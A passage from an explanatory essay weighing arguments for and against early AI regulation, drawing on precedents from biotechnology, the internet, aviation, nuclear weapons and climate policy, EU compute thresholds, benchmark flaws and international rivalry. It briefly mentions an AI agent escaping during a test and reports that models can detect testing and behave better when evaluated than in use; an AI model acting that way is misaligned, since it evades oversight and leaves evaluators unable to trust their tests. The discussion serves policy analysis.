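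On this view, waiting lets legislators learn which dangers are real, while laws on fraud and negligence deal with the worst conduct in the meantime. A rule written early may be designed for the wrong technology, as Britain's Locomotive Act was. Developers can also correct many software faults faster than a manufacturer can rebuild an aircraft.

Biotechnology is a weaker argument for waiting to regulate than it first appears, because researchers worked under strict containment from the start and officials loosened the rules only as evidence came in. It is a precedent for provisional rules. Bommasani and colleagues treat the internet as a warning against waiting. In 1988 a student's experimental program spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of connected machines within a day. Researchers had described such security weaknesses years before, but by the time the network became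 commercial, its basic design was hard to change. Still, nobody knows whether officials in the 1970s could have demanded better security without stifling the network.

Another objection is that AI is too general for one regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that many risks come from how people use a particular system, not from the underlying model's abilities. Britain has separate regulators for medicines, food, finance, aviation and nuclear power, each with its own aims and expertise. A single AI agency would have to duplicate that expertise or do without it. The institute wanted stronger regulation, but its point is a reason not to give one body the whole job.

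The objection is persuasive for AI in hospitals and banks. It does not cover a stolen model or an agent that escapes during a test, because no hospital or bank is involved yet. A small body could supervise the few companies that train the most capable models and leave particular uses to existing regulators.

### Harm that is hard to trace or too large to repeat

Harm from AI can be harder to trace to a manufacturer than a plane crash. Someone who loses money to a fraudulent email usually cannot tell whether an AI model wrote it, let alone which one. Lawsuits and insurance work badly when harm cannot be traced to a company, which strengthens the case for acting before harm occurs, especially by requiring developers to keep records. Developers who run models on their own servers can log what users ask, so investigators might trace some misuse more easily than doctors could trace a cancer to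 a brand of cigarette. But developers would not have these logs for models that criminals run on their own computers.

Most of the reforms compared in the previous section followed a disaster, and aviation became safe partly by learning from many crashes. Society can't rely on learning this way from a harm it might not recover from. If AI could cause such a harm, that is the best reason to act beforehand, but experts disagree about whether it could. Bommasani and colleagues quote an international scientific report that describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early measures may prove unnecessary, but waiting may make protection impossible.

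Bommasani and colleagues add that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive harm. But physicists have a well-tested theory of nuclear explosions, and AI researchers have nothing comparable for an AI catastrophe. Bommasani and colleagues also cite the Stern Review, a British government study of climate change that put the cost of reducing emissions at about 1 per cent of world output a year and the cost of inaction at 5 to 20 per cent. Nobody has the evidence to make a similar estimate for AI. The possibility of enormous harm is therefore a better reason for inexpensive precautions and research on the danger than for a general ban.

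### Fast-changing models and unreliable tests

Regulators took more than three years to finish the Volcker rule. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains that AI law can fall behind in less time than that. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it work longer on each question or make many attempts. In Ansari's example, an ability that needs 10²⁶ training calculations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that tries repeatedly, which would put the second model below the EU threshold.

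This speed weakens the case for detailed technical rules but strengthens the case for setting up a regulator early, because officials need years to hire experts and learn how the companies work. Legislators can put general duties in the law, let the regulator update the thresholds, and set dates on which rules expire unless renewed.

Poor measurement is harder to work around. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reviews the problems with benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. Once buyers and investors watch a benchmark, developers aim for a high score, and test questions can leak into training data. In the paper's simulation of the AI market, keeping the questions secret brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further from it on a few. A simulation can suggest problems to look for but cannot show that they occur in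 practice. Bommasani and colleagues add that models can often detect when someone is testing them, so a model might behave better in a test than in use.

These problems weaken the case for pass-or-fail approval, because an official test can cause harm if it measures the wrong thing, as the airbag test did. The case for giving outside researchers access to models is no weaker, since that access would help them develop better tests.

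### Rival states and developers who warn of danger

A seat belt protects an American driver whether or not other countries require one, but people can use an AI model far from the country that regulates its developer. A government that slows its own developers might give the lead to a rival with weaker safeguards and still suffer from the rival's mistakes. This weakens the case for limits that slow developers substantially if only one country adopts them. Rivalry matters much less for incident reports and whistleblower protection, which would hardly slow a developer down, and it is a reason to require better security against theft. Countries can also set conditions for foreign companies that want to sell there, as European governments did when they banned American pork.

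Rivals could agree on limits if each could check that the other was keeping them. Brundage and colleagues designed their highest level of audit partly for a possible agreement between the United States and China on basic safety standards. They compare it to arms control, where each side assumes the other may cheat. Until such audits are feasible, governments would have to rely on their own intelligence services or weaker checks.

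Cigarette companies denied for decades that their product was deadly. By contrast, many AI researchers and executives signed a 2023 statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. These warnings strengthen the case for acting early, because governments do not have to spend years establishing that the danger deserves attention. A developer that has issued such a warning will also find it harder to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

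But insiders can be sincere and still be wrong, as the gene-splicing researchers were about many of their fears in 1974. A warning can also advertise a product's power or distract from less dramatic harms. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, critics said the British government's 2023 AI safety summit drew attention away from such harms. A developer's warning gives officials good reason to demand the tests and internal records behind it, but it cannot replace that evidence.
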